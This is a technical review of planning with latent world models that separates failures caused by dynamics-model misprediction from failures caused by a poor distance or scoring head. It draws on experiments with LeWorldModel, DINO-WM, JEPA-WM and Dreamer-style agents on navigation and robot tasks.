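*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compares prediction errors that can change a plan's score with errors that can't. The experiment uses a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers describing each state affect the task, including the agent's position and whether it holds the key. The other six describe distractions such as a changing colour.

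Wang and colleagues gave their planner the true reward and the exact value of every state, so the head was perfect and any loss relative to a perfect dynamics model came from misprediction. They then varied the amount of noise added to the relevant numbers and to the distractions. One model had noise only on the distractions and succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes. Another had nearly all its harmful noise on the relevant numbers and succeeded in 37 per cent, although the two models' total errors differed by only 1 per cent. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers.

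Which numbers matter depends on the task. Noise on a colour did no harm at first. When Wang and colleagues changed the rules so that the colour showed which of two exits was safe, the success rate with the same dynamics model fell from 97 to 82 per cent.

Of the 55 models, 48 had artificial noise and seven had learned from data. The measure failed to rank those seven. The one with the lowest error on the relevant numbers succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes, because its predictions drifted into states unlike its training data. Another model was trained on random play, which rarely included the agent picking up a key. After a pickup, it gave the "carrying" variable a value of 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door, and the planner never reached the goal. Such a rare mistake hardly changes the average error, even when the average covers only the relevant numbers.

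### Planning with a perfect dynamics model

The matched-candidate test scores a fixed set of plans. Alternatively, the planner can search with the real simulator from the start. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this on 16 robot tasks, such as opening drawers and pushing objects. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the robot's hand and the objects closest to a target state.

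With the simulator, success was 92 per cent when the target lay five steps ahead and 41 per cent when it lay 20 steps ahead. The planner used exact outcomes and exact physical distances, so neither a dynamics model nor an encoder can be responsible for this drop. Physical distance was a misleading measure of progress. To close a drawer, for example, a robot may first have to move its hand away from its final position, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead will count this as lost progress.

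The latent planner had the same weakness. About 75 of 100 random action sequences scored better than an expert's actions on the drawer-closing task, with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 video encoder and a target 20 steps ahead. When the planner predicted all 20 steps, the expert's actions always scored best. Across five frozen encoders, planning with five-step predictions ranked expert actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, while whole tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A dynamics model 81 times larger predicted more accurately but didn't extend this range.

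When the goal was an image of the finished task, predicting 30 steps ahead instead of five raised the success rate from 30 to 47 per cent with the same amount of computation. Keeping the five-step predictions but supplying intermediate targets from an expert's run raised it from 30 to 76 per cent. A distance measure can therefore be useful for reaching nearby targets even if it is a poor guide to a distant goal.

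With targets 20 steps ahead, the planner using the learned model succeeded in 40 per cent of episodes and the planner using the simulator in 41 per cent. This is weak evidence that misprediction was harmless, because the simulator planner used physical distance and the learned planner used latent distance. On a set of eight tasks, the learned planner did better with five-step predictions, at 17 per cent against 4 per cent. When both predicted all 20 steps within the same computing budget, the simulator planner did better, at 46 per cent against 29 per cent. Better prediction may explain some of that lead, but so may the different distance measures.

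*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept LeWorldModel's encoder, distance formula and search budget, and replaced only its dynamics model with the real simulator. Success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 per cent on Cube but fell from 87.7 to 85.5 per cent on TwoRoom. Removing misprediction from the search thus fixed fewer than a third of the failures on Cube and, on balance, none on TwoRoom.

Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the search. In 86 of 87 failed TwoRoom episodes and 127 of 139 failed Cube episodes, none of the candidate sequences they recorded reached the goal, so a better score could not have selected a successful one from among them.

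But the score also determines where the search goes. When a recorded set did contain successful sequences, they made up about 93 to 95 per cent of it, which suggests that the search had already settled on one region. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeWorldModel's distance formula has false low points in TwoRoom, far from the goal, and that the agent got stuck in such a region in every failed episode. For one goal, the rank correlation between latent distance and the length of the real path was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over both rooms. Missing candidates may therefore result from misclassification rather than from a separate fault in the search. Changing only the distance formula can test this.

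## Experiments that change only the planning objective

Giving LeWorldModel's planner an exact simulator didn't raise its success on TwoRoom, so the distance formula is the next possible cause to test. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested the formula alone by freezing the encoder and dynamics model and replacing only the head.

The experiments use two versions of LeWorldModel. The released model has the weights Maes and colleagues published, and Singh trained the reproduced model from scratch. Each episode takes its start and its goal image from the same recording. With the reproduced model, the agent reached 94 per cent of its goals when the goal came 25 frames after the start and it had 50 steps. It reached 26 per cent when the goal came 100 frames after the start and it had 150 steps. In both cases the agent planned 25 steps ahead, executed all of them and then replanned.

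Worsening predictions could explain the drop, so Singh ran the dynamics model on recorded actions and compared its predicted latents with the encodings of the real frames. After 25 steps, its error was 9 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves. After 75 steps, three times the planner's maximum horizon, it was 19 per cent. This test covers only recorded actions, and a search can choose more unusual ones.

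The distance formula did much worse. Singh rendered images of the agent at real positions, encoded them, and compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

This comparison does not use the dynamics model, so the fault is misclassification. Latent distance is informative close to the goal and nearly flat beyond 80 units. Past about 120 units it falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can improve a plan's score. The overall correlation between latent and true distance is 0.426. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began.

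Yet a linear probe recovered the agent's position from the same latent states with an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.72 units, so the encoder had kept that information.

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the distance formula makes so little use of this information. The paper's probe reads position from two directions in a 192-dimensional latent space, so the squared distance from the predicted latent to the goal splits into a part along those two directions and a part along the others. The position part was only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent of the total. At 0.6 per cent, halving the agent's distance from the goal lowers the total by 0.45 per cent, and a slightly larger increase along the other directions outweighs that gain. Planning with the position part alone succeeded in 90.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.7 per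 cent using only the rest.

### Replacing the distance formula

Singh tried two new heads. The first uses the linear probe to read positions from the predicted latent and the encoded goal, then computes the distance between them. The second is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two latent states. It learned from pairs of frames in the same recording, labeled with the number of frames between them, and needed no position data.

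| Model and goal | Latent distance | Decoded position | Learned step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced model, 25 frames ahead | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Reproduced model, 100 frames ahead | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Released model, 100 frames ahead | 14% | 70% | 34% |

In 50 episodes with distant goals on the reproduced model, planning with the learned step count solved 37 that latent distance had failed and failed one that latent distance had solved. With only 50 steps, it reached 92 per cent of these goals, against 20 per cent for latent distance. The direct measurement and the repair both indicate that misclassification caused most of the failures on that model.

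Li and colleagues found the same effect with a similar step-count network and three training runs of LeWorldModel. On 100 long-distance episodes, average success rose from 7.0 to 96.7 per cent, using a network that was not trained on any of the test recordings. For PLDM, it rose from 32.7 to 84.0 per cent. A network trained on shuffled step counts scored 0 per cent with both models, so the gain came from the step-count labels, not just from adding a trainable head.

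Other environments with walls give similar results. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) placed a ball at every legal position in a two-room world. They encoded each rendered image with I-JEPA, a frozen general-purpose image encoder, and compared its latent distance to the goal with the length of the shortest legal path. Near the goal, the two often agreed. Farther away, latent distance could favour a position just across the wall that looked similar to the goal but was a long way from it through the doorway.

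Their repair is a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the predicted latent and the encoded goal before the planner measures the distance between them. The training data come from the planner's own attempts. These begin near each goal, where the original distance works, and then move gradually outward. For an earlier observation e and a later observation l on a successful route, the loss is

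max{0, m + c(l) − c(e)}

where c is the adapted distance to the goal and m is a margin. The loss disappears once the later observation is closer to the goal by at least m. With the encoder and dynamics model frozen, success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 episodes in the two-room world and from 41 to 48 of 50 in a U-shaped maze. When the wall blocked the straight path to the goal, it rose from 4 to 22 of 23.

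Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and doorway without retraining the adapter. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the original formula picked the one with the shorter path 48.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, while the adapter picked it 77.1 per cent of the time. They made this comparison on real rendered positions and did not test planning in the new layouts.

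### Why a less accurate distance can plan better

The learned step count correlates less strongly with true straight-line distance than the decoded position does (0.819 versus 0.990), but it leads to better planning. Singh attributes this to the wall. Two points on opposite sides of it may be close together but many steps apart, because the agent has to go through the door.

To test this, Singh compared pairs of positions that were the same straight-line distance apart. For pairs 60 to 80 units apart, the network estimated an average of 45.0 steps if both positions were in the same room and 56.4 if the wall separated them. Over all the distances tested, its estimates were 24 per cent higher for pairs separated by the wall. Latent distance was 4 per cent lower for those pairs, and the distance between decoded positions was unchanged by construction.

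The explanation is plausible, but the difference in success is weak evidence for it. The two heads solved 49 and 44 of the same 50 episodes, and an exact paired test of that result can't give a p-value below 0.0625. The wall also can't explain most of the original failures, because a head that doesn't account for it had already raised success from 26 to 88 per cent. An earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), found that the reproduced model with plain latent distance succeeded no less often on goals across the wall than on equally distant goals in the same room (20.9 against 14.5 per cent).

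The results of Li and colleagues complicate the explanation further. On one set of candidate plans, their step-count network was a less accurate measure of distance than decoded position, even when distance meant the length of the real route, including the detour. The rank correlations were 0.73 for the network and 0.86 for decoded position. Yet the network planned slightly better in a separate test, with 97.5 per cent success against 94.2 per cent for decoded position.

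### Better predictions with a worse distance

Singh also measured latent distance in two earlier models trained on incomplete action data. Their dynamics models received only one of every five actions but had to predict the result of all five.

| Model | One-step prediction error | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Success 100 frames ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second early model | 0.829 | 0.872 | 80% |
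| First early model | Not reported | 0.846 | 66% |
| Reproduced model | 0.116 | 0.445 | 26% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 0.423 | 14% |

An error of 1 here means the prediction is no better than assuming nothing moves. All four success rates come from planning with plain latent distance.

The four models rank in the same order by success rate as by quality of the distance, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Singh adds that success runs inversely with prediction accuracy, but of the last two models in the table, the more accurate one succeeds more often. The table does show that a model with poor predictions and a usable distance can beat one with good predictions and a nearly useless distance.

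A possible cause is that complete action data led the encoder to spread its latent states over more dimensions. By one measure, the first early model used 18.6 of its 192 dimensions and the reproduced model used 67.8, although position was equally easy to read from both. The extra dimensions would make position count for less in the distance formula. If this is right, the complete action data both reduced misprediction and increased misclassification.

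Singh's experiments can't establish that cause, because several training settings changed together. The two papers also report one of these settings differently. The later paper lists one frame of context for both early models, but the earlier paper lists three for the first of them, the same as for the reproduced model. Each model is also a single training run, and Singh's earlier work shows how much that matters. In a pre-registered test, one of the early models did 39 percentage points better on goals in the same room than on equally distant goals across the wall (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸). Correcting the scale of the actions cut the advantage to 13 points, and on the reproduced model it disappeared.

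### When a head fails on predicted latents

On the released model, the learned step count lost its advantage. Planning with it reached 34 per cent of the distant goals, while planning with decoded position reached 70 per cent using the same encoder and dynamics model.

Singh attributes this to a mismatch between training and use. The step-count network learned from pairs of real encodings, but the planner gives it a predicted latent and an encoded goal. To measure the effect, Singh tested the network twice on the same held-out pairs, once with the real frame's encoding and once with the dynamics model's predicted latent for that frame. A later version learned from both kinds of pair.

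| Model and head | Average error on real encodings (frames) | Average error on predicted latents (frames) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced model, trained on encodings | 12.47 | 12.86 | 3% |
| Released model, trained on encodings | 10.37 | 18.04 | 74% |
| Released model, trained on both | 7.37 | 8.21 | 11% |

We can apply the identity in this test because an estimated step count, unlike squared latent distance, has the same unit as the true count. Let C be the number of frames between the two images. For the released model with its first head, the average absolute value is 10.37 frames for c(z) − C and 18.04 for c(p) − C. The misprediction c(p) − c(z) must therefore average at least 7.67 frames in absolute value. For the reproduced model, the lower bound is 0.39 frames. The actual averages could be larger, because misprediction and misclassification can partly cancel.

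The added error on predicted latents is therefore misprediction, but Singh removed most of it without changing the dynamics model. Training the head on both kinds of latent lowered the minimum from 7.67 to 0.84 frames, although the predicted latents were as far from the real encodings as before. The two errors can be separated here, but identifying an error as misprediction doesn't show that the dynamics model needs repair, because a head that tolerates the difference between predicted and real latents can also reduce it.

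Planning with decoded position reached 70 per cent of the goals from predicted latents, which supports this reading because the latents must still have contained much of the position information. A linear probe also responds in proportion to any shift in its input, whereas a network with several layers may respond erratically to inputs unlike its training data. Kwon and colleagues found that their fixed obstacle probe did worse on imagined states and attributed this entirely to the dynamics model. Singh's result shows that this doesn't follow, because a probe trained on imagined states might recover some of the lost performance.

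The mismatch can't fully explain the 34 per cent, however, because the head that produced that figure was trained on both kinds of latent. Its average error on predicted latents was 8.21 frames, smaller than the 12.86 frames of the head that reached 98 per cent on the reproduced model. Both errors were measured on recorded actions, whereas the planner compares 9,000 action sequences per search and may find some whose predicted latents the head wrongly places close to the goal. Checking this would require executing the plans the search chose and recording c(p), c(z) and the true distance for each.

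*Progress-JEPA* (2026) applies the remedy during training, by learning a step-count head together with the latent model and including a loss on imagined sequences as long as those used in planning. The estimated number of steps from one state to another can differ from the number for the return. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, however, its planner uses plain latent distance instead.

### Scoring a plan at the wrong time

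A planner can also choose badly even when both its prediction and its head are correct. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that imagine H steps but execute only the first K before replanning. The usual formula scores the state after H steps, which the agent may never reach because it replans first.

Suppose the goal is four steps away and the planner imagines five steps but executes only the first. Plan A goes straight to the goal and stays there. Plan B waits for one step and then goes. Both end at the goal, so a perfect head gives them equal scores. If the planner picks B, it waits, replans and faces the same choice, so it could wait forever.

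The identity needs another term to include this error. Let C_H be the true merit of the state after the whole plan and C_K the true merit of the state in which the planner replans. Then

c(p_H) − C_K = [c(p_H) − c(z_H)] + [c(z_H) − C_H] + [C_H − C_K]

The first two brackets are misprediction and misclassification, and both are 0 for plan B. The last bracket is the error from scoring the plan at the wrong time. Without it, an engineer who compared the score with what the agent achieved after K steps would blame the difference on the dynamics model or the head.

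Vesessook and Yang report that scoring the state after K steps repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom, and that summing the costs along the whole imagined path helped substantially across a broader set of tasks. The TwoRoom planners used by Singh and by Li and colleagues execute every imagined step, so this error can't explain their results.

Correct timing wasn't enough in a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the agent first has to move away from the goal. Planning with the best single score reached 26.5 per cent of the goals, while methods that chose intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8 to 92.7 per cent of cases. Singh's step-count head reached 98 per cent, but with different goals and controllers, which may explain the apparent conflict. Training data may matter as well. A head that Li and colleagues trained on true route lengths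 scored 0 per cent when the training data left out all positions near the doorway and 100 per cent when it included enough of them.

### Where the distance formula is not the main problem

Most of the large gains come from simple navigation tasks, where two states can be close in latent space even when the route between them is long. Even in these tasks, a new head may not transfer to a different layout. When Li and colleagues replaced TwoRoom's vertical wall with a horizontal one, the planner reached none of the goals using a head trained on the original layout.

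Results on block pushing are more mixed. For goals 50 frames ahead on PushT, Li and colleagues trained a head on the true physical distances between recorded states. Across 96 candidate plans per episode, the head's scores on predicted latents had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the real final distances, compared with 0.490 for latent distance. Success rose only from 40 to 42 per cent, or to 52.7 per cent when the planner combined the head's score with latent distance. Because the head scored predicted latents, the high correlation means that neither misprediction nor misclassification badly disturbed the ranking of those candidates. The remaining failures may come from other plans that the search generates, or from small errors in contact that the agent can't correct.

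In other tasks, misprediction is the larger problem. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) tested planners on Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, using goals close enough to fall within the imagined plan. The usual latent distance separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 when applied to the real outcomes, but only 0.54, close to chance, when applied to the predicted outcomes of the same plans. The distance formula was the same in both cases, so the drop came from errors in the predictions.

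Jia and colleagues then retrieved human or scripted demonstrations that began and ended with the robot's hand in roughly the right places. They solved 127 of 168 new tasks by averaging the 30 closest action sequences and executing the result, without using the model. When they used the model to choose among the demonstrations, they solved at most 87.

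## Experiments that lengthen the search

A longer search with the same encoder, dynamics model and head finds plans with better scores. If the plans fail more often while their scores keep improving, the search is selecting for errors in the score, because only the length of the search has changed.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this by running the cross-entropy method for 30 iterations, with 300 action sequences in each. After every iteration, they executed all 25 actions of the current plan, the mean of the 30 best sequences, from the original starting state. They recorded whether the agent reached the goal, along with the plan's predicted cost and reached cost. The predicted cost is the planner's measure of distance from the predicted latent to the goal. The reached cost is the same measure applied to the frame that the simulator produced.

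On Wall, a DINO-WM task with a door between two rooms, the plan solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39 per cent after 30, and 28 per cent after 60. Over the first 30 iterations the median predicted cost kept falling, but the median reached cost rose from iteration 11 onward. With LeWorldModel, success fell from a peak of 68 per cent to 64 per cent on Cube and from 80 to 77 per cent on TwoRoom.

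These averages understate the losses because newly solved problems offset some of the lost ones. On Wall, the search found a successful plan for 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, or 52 per cent. This share was 16 per cent on Cube and 7 per cent on TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues call it the adversarial rate, by analogy with images optimized to fool a classifier. They measured it for 13 combinations of model, task and planner, some of which used MPPI, a planner that averages sampled sequences and gives more weight to those that score better. The rate was between 14 and 68 per cent for seven combinations and at most 8 per cent for the other six.

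The rate allows the planner 30 chances to solve each problem, so a plan that hovers at the edge of the goal region can raise the rate without any steady decline. This alone could produce rates of 7 or 8 per cent. On Wall, however, the success rate itself fell by 17 percentage points.

### How much of the loss is misprediction

A plan counts as adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal and it doesn't. Either misprediction or misclassification could cause this. Suppose an early plan succeeds with a predicted cost of 5 and a reached cost of 6, and a later plan fails with a predicted cost of 1. If the later plan's reached cost is 20, misprediction made it look better than it was. If its reached cost is 2, the prediction was nearly right, but the distance formula gave the failed plan a lower cost than the successful one, which is misclassification.

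The Wall results fit the first pattern, since the reached cost and the number of failures rose together. If misclassification had caused the decline, the reached cost would have kept falling as the plans got worse. On Cube and TwoRoom, the reached cost also stopped falling or rose. But these costs are medians over all problems, and the paper doesn't report how many of the lost problems fit the second pattern. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost on every problem that allowed a comparison, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube. Comparing the reached costs of the same pairs of plans would show how many of these reversals came from each error.

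Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from single iterations on Wall. At iteration 10, the difference between two candidates' reached costs was, on average, 85 per cent of the difference between their predicted costs. At iteration 20, it was 44 per cent. Both costs use the same distance measure, so this growing discrepancy is misprediction.

The cause on Wall was a fault in the training data, which include the agent's position as well as images. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The dynamics model learned both rates and still had a normal validation loss. It therefore predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the search found plans with oversized actions that exploited this error. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39 to 82 per cent and cut the adversarial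 rate from 52 to 5 per cent. Fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped.

These faulty labels describe what an action does, not whether its outcome is good, so they cause misprediction rather than misclassification. Correcting them cut the failure rate on Wall from 61% to 18%. The remaining failures could come from misprediction, misclassification or the search.

Wall is therefore a poor guide to how often models trained on sound data fail this way. But the fault can't explain the losses on other tasks, such as LeWorldModel's adversarial rate of 47 per cent on Reacher. Misprediction is a likely cause there too, because Min and colleagues found that LeWorldModel ranked real outcomes on that task almost perfectly.

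### When more search helps

Longer searches often improve planning. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small search (five rounds of 64 sequences) with a large one (30 rounds of 300) on DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, a related model with the same encoder. For JEPA-WM, the large search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent on Push-T, from 27.1 to 73.6 per cent on Wall, and from 61.8 to 77.1 per cent on PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a point in a maze. DINO-WM also improved on all three.

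Testing only two search sizes can't show whether performance peaks between them, so these results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues. The early rounds may bring most of the improvement, and the later ones may undo part of it. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports 96 per cent success with both eight and 30 iterations on one version of Push-T.

Zhang and Li also measured the two errors in the candidates from the last round of the small search. They executed 64 candidates in each of 144 episodes and compared the physical result of the best-scoring candidate with the best physical result among the 64. In the table, 0 means that the best-scoring candidate always had the best result, and 1 means that choosing by score was no better than choosing at random.

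| Task | JEPA-WM, predicted latents | JEPA-WM, realized latents | DINO-WM, predicted latents | DINO-WM, realized latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Using realized latents removes about nine tenths of the loss on PointMaze but only about one tenth on Push-T, so the loss is mostly misprediction on PointMaze and mostly misclassification on Push-T. Tian and colleagues found that DINO-WM lost none of its solved problems on either task when the search was longer. A large error of either kind among the final candidates therefore doesn't mean that a longer search will do harm.

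One reason is that the candidates become alike by the end of a large search, so even a poor choice among them barely lowers the success rate. After the large search on PointMaze, JEPA-WM's best-scoring candidate succeeded in 75.7 per cent of episodes and a random one in 76.9 per cent.

More search can't supply information that the head lacks. Sommer and Schilling found that when latent distance was a bad guide to the time needed to reach a goal, a learned critic fixed failures that additional search did not.

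### Why the predictions look normal

If bad plans led to strange predicted latents, a planner could detect and reject them. Tian and colleagues tested this idea on problems that an earlier plan had already solved. They used AUC, where chance is 0.5, to measure how well various scores separated later plans that still worked from those that failed.

The predicted cost had an AUC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted latent to the nearest training example had AUCs of 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty measures had AUCs of 0.56 and 0.63. No measure of how extreme the planned actions were exceeded 0.63 on either task.

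Selection explains most of this, because the search keeps only plans whose predicted end states are close to the goal, whether or not the predictions are right. The goal is the encoding of a real image, so a wrong prediction that lands near it also looks realistic. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real frames are.

Limiting the actions to the range in the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent but left it at 16 per cent on Cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

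### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues tests whether a plan's predicted latents are consistent with the actions that are supposed to produce them. It uses a small inverse-dynamics network, which takes two consecutive latent states and estimates the action that led from the first to the second. The network learns from encodings of real frames. During planning, it receives consecutive predicted latents, and the planner compares its estimates with the planned actions.

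The models in the study predict one latent state for every five actions, so the latents before and after them can't determine each action separately. In one dimension, the actions 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the actions 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 could both move an agent by five units, so the check compares only the sum. If the planned actions add up to 10 but the predicted movement matches a sum of 5, the mismatch is (5 − 10)² = 25. On TwoRoom, the network predicted these sums with an R² of 0.96, while a network that predicted single actions scored −0.04.

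The planner then minimizes

predicted cost + λ × average mismatch

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a sound plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1, and a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 5. Without the penalty, the bad plan wins. With λ = 1, the totals are 4 and 6, and the sound plan wins. The mismatch doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably across all problems. It only has to be larger for the bad plan than for a good alternative in the same search, by enough to outweigh the difference in predicted cost.

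After 30 iterations, the check raised success from 39 to 76 per cent on Wall, from 64 to 79 per cent on Cube and from 77 to 81 per cent on TwoRoom. For MPPI with JEPA-WM, it raised success on Wall from 56 to 94 per cent. Stopping the search at its best iteration would have given 56 per cent on Wall and 68 per cent on Cube. Penalizing disagreement among five dynamics models, a more conventional remedy, reached 61 per cent on Wall.

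The gain on Cube shows that misprediction can matter even where misclassification dominates the ranking of the last candidates, as in Min and colleagues' test. The penalty applies in every iteration, so it can change where the search ends.

Replanning reduces the check's benefit on Wall. The standard procedure there stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. Success after a second plan was 88 per cent without the check and 89 per cent with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70 to 81 per cent with replanning.

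The penalty can also reject good plans. It didn't significantly improve success for planners with low adversarial rates, and with JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The search can also still exploit errors, because the mismatch is part of the objective and a longer search therefore optimizes against the inverse-dynamics network too. On Wall, success with the penalty fell from 76 per cent after 30 iterations to 65 per cent after 60.

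### Errors that the check can't catch

The earlier diamond example shows the limits of this method. System A predicts diamond for actions that make glass. An inverse-dynamics network that has learned how diamond is made would infer different actions from the predicted change, and the penalty for the mismatch would lower the plan's score. System B correctly predicts glass, but its head scores the glass as diamond. The actions agree with the predicted change, so the mismatch is 0 and the penalty doesn't change the plan's score, whatever the value of λ.

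The check can miss mispredictions as well. If a robot's hand moves as planned but the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a block will follow it, the network could infer the right action from the hand alone. The two networks may also share an error because they learn from the same recordings.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies a similar test to robot models that generate actions and an imagined future together. A high score means that the actions and the imagined future are compatible, but it does not show that the future is desirable. Being able to recover actions from latent changes does not guarantee good planning either. In *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), probes recovered actions about equally well from the latent changes of two encoders, but one encoder led to lower success on Push-T.

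### Planning by gradient descent

The cross-entropy method compares sampled plans. A gradient-based planner differentiates through the dynamics model to calculate how a small change to each action would affect the predicted score, then adjusts all the actions to improve that score. This is efficient, but it can also lead the planner straight towards the model's errors.

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, using models that predict physical measurements rather than latent states. They gave the planner the true reward function, so any gap between predicted and real rewards had to come from misprediction. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a gradient optimizer found plans with high predicted rewards and much lower real ones. The cross-entropy method showed a smaller gap, and neither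 method had the problem on the simpler Cartpole task. In a simulated chemical reactor, 10,000 gradient steps produced a plan that broke the pressure limit when executed.

The remedy was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. It changes unfamiliar sequences more than familiar ones, and the planner subtracts the size of this change from the predicted reward. Gradient planning on Half-cheetah failed completely without this penalty but achieved an average return of 12,796 with it, compared with 10,955 for the cross-entropy method alone. The penalty also discouraged exploration, and agents trained with it stopped improving after about 10 episodes.

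*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in DINO-WM. It subtracted the predicted cost from the reached cost to measure misprediction directly. On 50 PointMaze problems, gradient planning steadily lowered the predicted cost but not the reached cost, so the gap grew. The cross-entropy method had almost no gap.

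The experiments retrained the dynamics model in two ways. The first ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and added the results to the training data. The second, adversarial training, slightly changed recorded latent states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the original next encoding. This smooths the model's response to small changes in its inputs.

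| Task | Gradient planning, original model | With the planner's own data | With adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training reduced the gap between the two costs, but adding the planner's own data did not. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient planning viable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one pass over at most 6,000 new plans per task. The success rates also don't measure how much misprediction the training removed, because a smoother cost makes good plans easier to find even when the predictions are no more accurate.

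More gradient steps can help. On Cube, *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* (2026) increased the number of steps from 10 to 200 for two latent models, and success rose from 66.1 to 72.7 per cent for one and from 66.3 to 79.1 per cent for the other.

The danger is greater when a planner can adjust latent states as well as actions. To avoid a long chain of predictions, some planners treat every intermediate latent state as a variable and penalize any difference between that state and the model's prediction from the previous one. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found that an optimizer could very slightly change a state far from the goal so that the model predicted reaching the goal in a single step with no action. The altered state may not match any real situation.

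Psenka and colleagues' planner, GRASP, blocks the gradients that would adjust a state to manipulate the next prediction, but keeps the gradients for actions. On PushT plans of 40 steps, it succeeded 59.0 per cent of the time with this block and 46.6 per cent without it. They measured success inside the learned model, so these rates don't measure how often the plans work in the simulator.

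## Agents trained inside Dreamer-style and video world models

Training a policy in imagination is also a long search for high scores, because over many updates the policy comes to favour actions whose predicted latents the reward head rates highly. Dreamer trains this head on latents inferred with the help of observations, then uses it in imagination to score latents predicted without them.

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, describe this mismatch in a Dreamer-type model that they trained on Lunar Lander. During training, the encoder receives the image or measurement that followed each action, so the reward head learns to read the action's reward from a latent state that already includes its visible result. In imagination there is no new observation, so the dynamics model has to predict the result. If it predicts success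 too often, the average imagined reward is too high even when the head labels every imagined outcome correctly.

Dreamer's consistency loss reduces such errors but can leave some in place. In DreamerV3, the loss switches off below 1 nat. Suppose a box holds either diamond or glass and its colour shows which, but the dynamics model ignores the colour and gives each a 50% chance. This mistake adds only 0.69 nat, so if the model predicts everything else perfectly, the loss won't correct it.

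*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that one part of the loss trains predictions to match encodings, and another pulls encodings towards the predictions. The second part discourages the encoder from storing details that are hard to predict. If one of those details marks success, the head that classifies success may lack the information it needs even when it has the real image, so reducing misprediction could increase misclassification.

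### Rewards that the head misses

An early study, *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023), compared predicted and true rewards over whole episodes and found that DreamerV3's reward head often failed to predict rare rewards at all. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the head missed most of the rewards for achievements such as collecting water. In a simulated desk task, it didn't reliably detect that the robot had completed the second of several jobs, and the policy never got past the first.

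Lee and colleagues blame the squared-error loss. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 4, a reward head that predicts it at step 5 is wrong by 1 at two steps, for a total loss of 2, while a head that always predicts 0 has a loss of only 1. This argument is incomplete, because a head that predicts 0.5 at both steps has a loss of only 0.5. The rarity of rewards also mattered, since showing the model more sequences that contained rewards improved learning, though less than their proposed remedy did.

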